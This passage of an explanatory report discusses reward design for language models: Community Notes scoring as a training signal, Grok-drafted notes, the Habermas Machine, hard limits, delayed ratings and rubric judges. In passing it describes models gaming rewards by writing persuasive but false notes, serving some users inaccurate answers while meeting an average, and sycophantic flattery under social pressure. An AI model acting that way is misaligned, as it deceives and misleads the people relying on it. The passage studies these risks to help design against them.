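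Exposure matters here too, because the penalty pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note that would eventually score 0.6 needs about 18 ratings to reach 0.40. The paper examined about 530,000 notes that had met every other main requirement, and a third of them needed only more ratings of the same quality.

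### Community Notes and language models

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), a team that included X staff, proposed using the note intercept as a reward for language models. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note, calculate the draft's intercept from those predictions, and reward the language model when the intercept was high. They warned that a model trained this way might write persuasive but false notes, or settle into a bland, inoffensive style. They suggested also rewarding originality to make blandness less likely.

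No published training run seems to do this. In February 2026, X began letting its model Grok draft notes and revise them after human ratings. The head of Community Notes told Engadget that the feature also offered "a new way to make models smarter" (*X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). But *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that rewrites the note and doesn't retrain the model. Final versions scored higher on average than first drafts, but only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human notes and 14.1% of notes that AI wrote alone. One cause was probably a lack of ratings, since these notes had a median of five raters, against 23 for human notes.

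AI can write widely acceptable notes without such training. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated its notes above human notes, though the advantage was smallest on the right. But only 13% of its notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of human notes, probably because the AI notes usually appeared later and got fewer ratings. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18). R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covered all AI writers over seven months and found that 18.0% of their notes reached helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

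The closest example of training on group agreement is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups that disagree about a political question. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), its developers fine-tuned a reward model on participants' rankings of draft statements, and a language model on statements they rated highly. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system then holds a simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the election uses a standard voting rule, not the Community Notes approach. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements. It also discusses the objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation's purpose of having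 people reason freely together.

For a chatbot, agreement is a suitable training signal on questions where people with different politics need a shared answer. It is less suited to humour or advice to one person, where an answer can be good even if most people have no use for it.

### Limits instead of weighted sums

The remaining methods change how a developer combines signals in a reward. One replaces a weighted sum with a hard limit, such as the minimum helpfulness score that Meta's researchers suggested for heart reactions.

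Suppose that answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for appeal, while answer B scores 0.6 and 1.0. With equal weights, B wins by 0.80 to 0.70. If appeal counts only for answers that score at least 0.8 for accuracy, A wins no matter how appealing B is. This minimum should apply to each answer rather than to the average, because a model could meet an average while giving a small group of users inaccurate answers.

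Another option is to raise whichever score is lowest. *MPO* (2025) describes an existing method that does this, MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model on its worst-performing reward so that no group's preferences are neglected. This approach works only if the scores are comparable. In the example above, it would choose B, whose lowest score is 0.6, over A, whose lowest is 0.5.

X uses hard limits to screen the notes Grok drafts, but not to train Grok. De and colleagues report that automatic checks reject spam, odd writing styles and drafts that a language model considers inaccurate. Only drafts that pass go to human raters. Checking accuracy first makes sense because raters may not notice a false claim in a well-written note, but the check can also wrongly reject a good note before anyone sees it.

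### Delayed ratings

A developer can also wait before asking whether an answer helped. A chatbot could ask a random sample of users a week later whether they followed its advice and would want similar advice again, and the developer could train a reward model on their answers. This assumes that users remember the conversation, that they know how things turned out, and that the advice affected the outcome. Few of these assumptions hold for requests such as writing a poem.

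The YouTube and Facebook results support waiting, since the early effects later reversed. But those companies measured activity in feeds, and waiting three months would be slow for a developer that releases a new model every few months. A practical compromise would be to train on immediate ratings and use delayed ones to check whether the answers the reward model scores highest still rate well later.

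### Checks against facts and written standards

Researchers have used written standards as rewards for language models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses two AI judges. One scores an answer's helpfulness from 0 to 5 against a written list of problems. The other checks for political bias by comparing the answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The helpfulness reward has more room to fall than to rise, since improving from 4 to 5 gains one point while dropping from 4 to 0 loses four. This works somewhat like a hard limit, because a few very bad answers cancel out many excellent ones.

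*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) breaks sycophancy into parts and scores each one. The model answers the same question under low, medium and high social pressure, with evidence that supports either the original position or the opposite one. It earns reward for following the evidence and resisting pressure, and loses reward for flattery or hedging. A single penalty for agreeing with the user would also punish the model when the user is right.

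With these methods, whoever writes the standard chooses the values. Reasonable people could disagree about which examples count as left-leaning or how much hedging is too much, and an AI judge adds its own biases when it applies the rules. Surveys have a milder form of the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a claim by former Facebook employees that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing its standard and asking a varied sample of users to judge some of the same answers without seeing the scores. Where their judgments differ from the scores, the developer at least learns which of its own preferences it is imposing.
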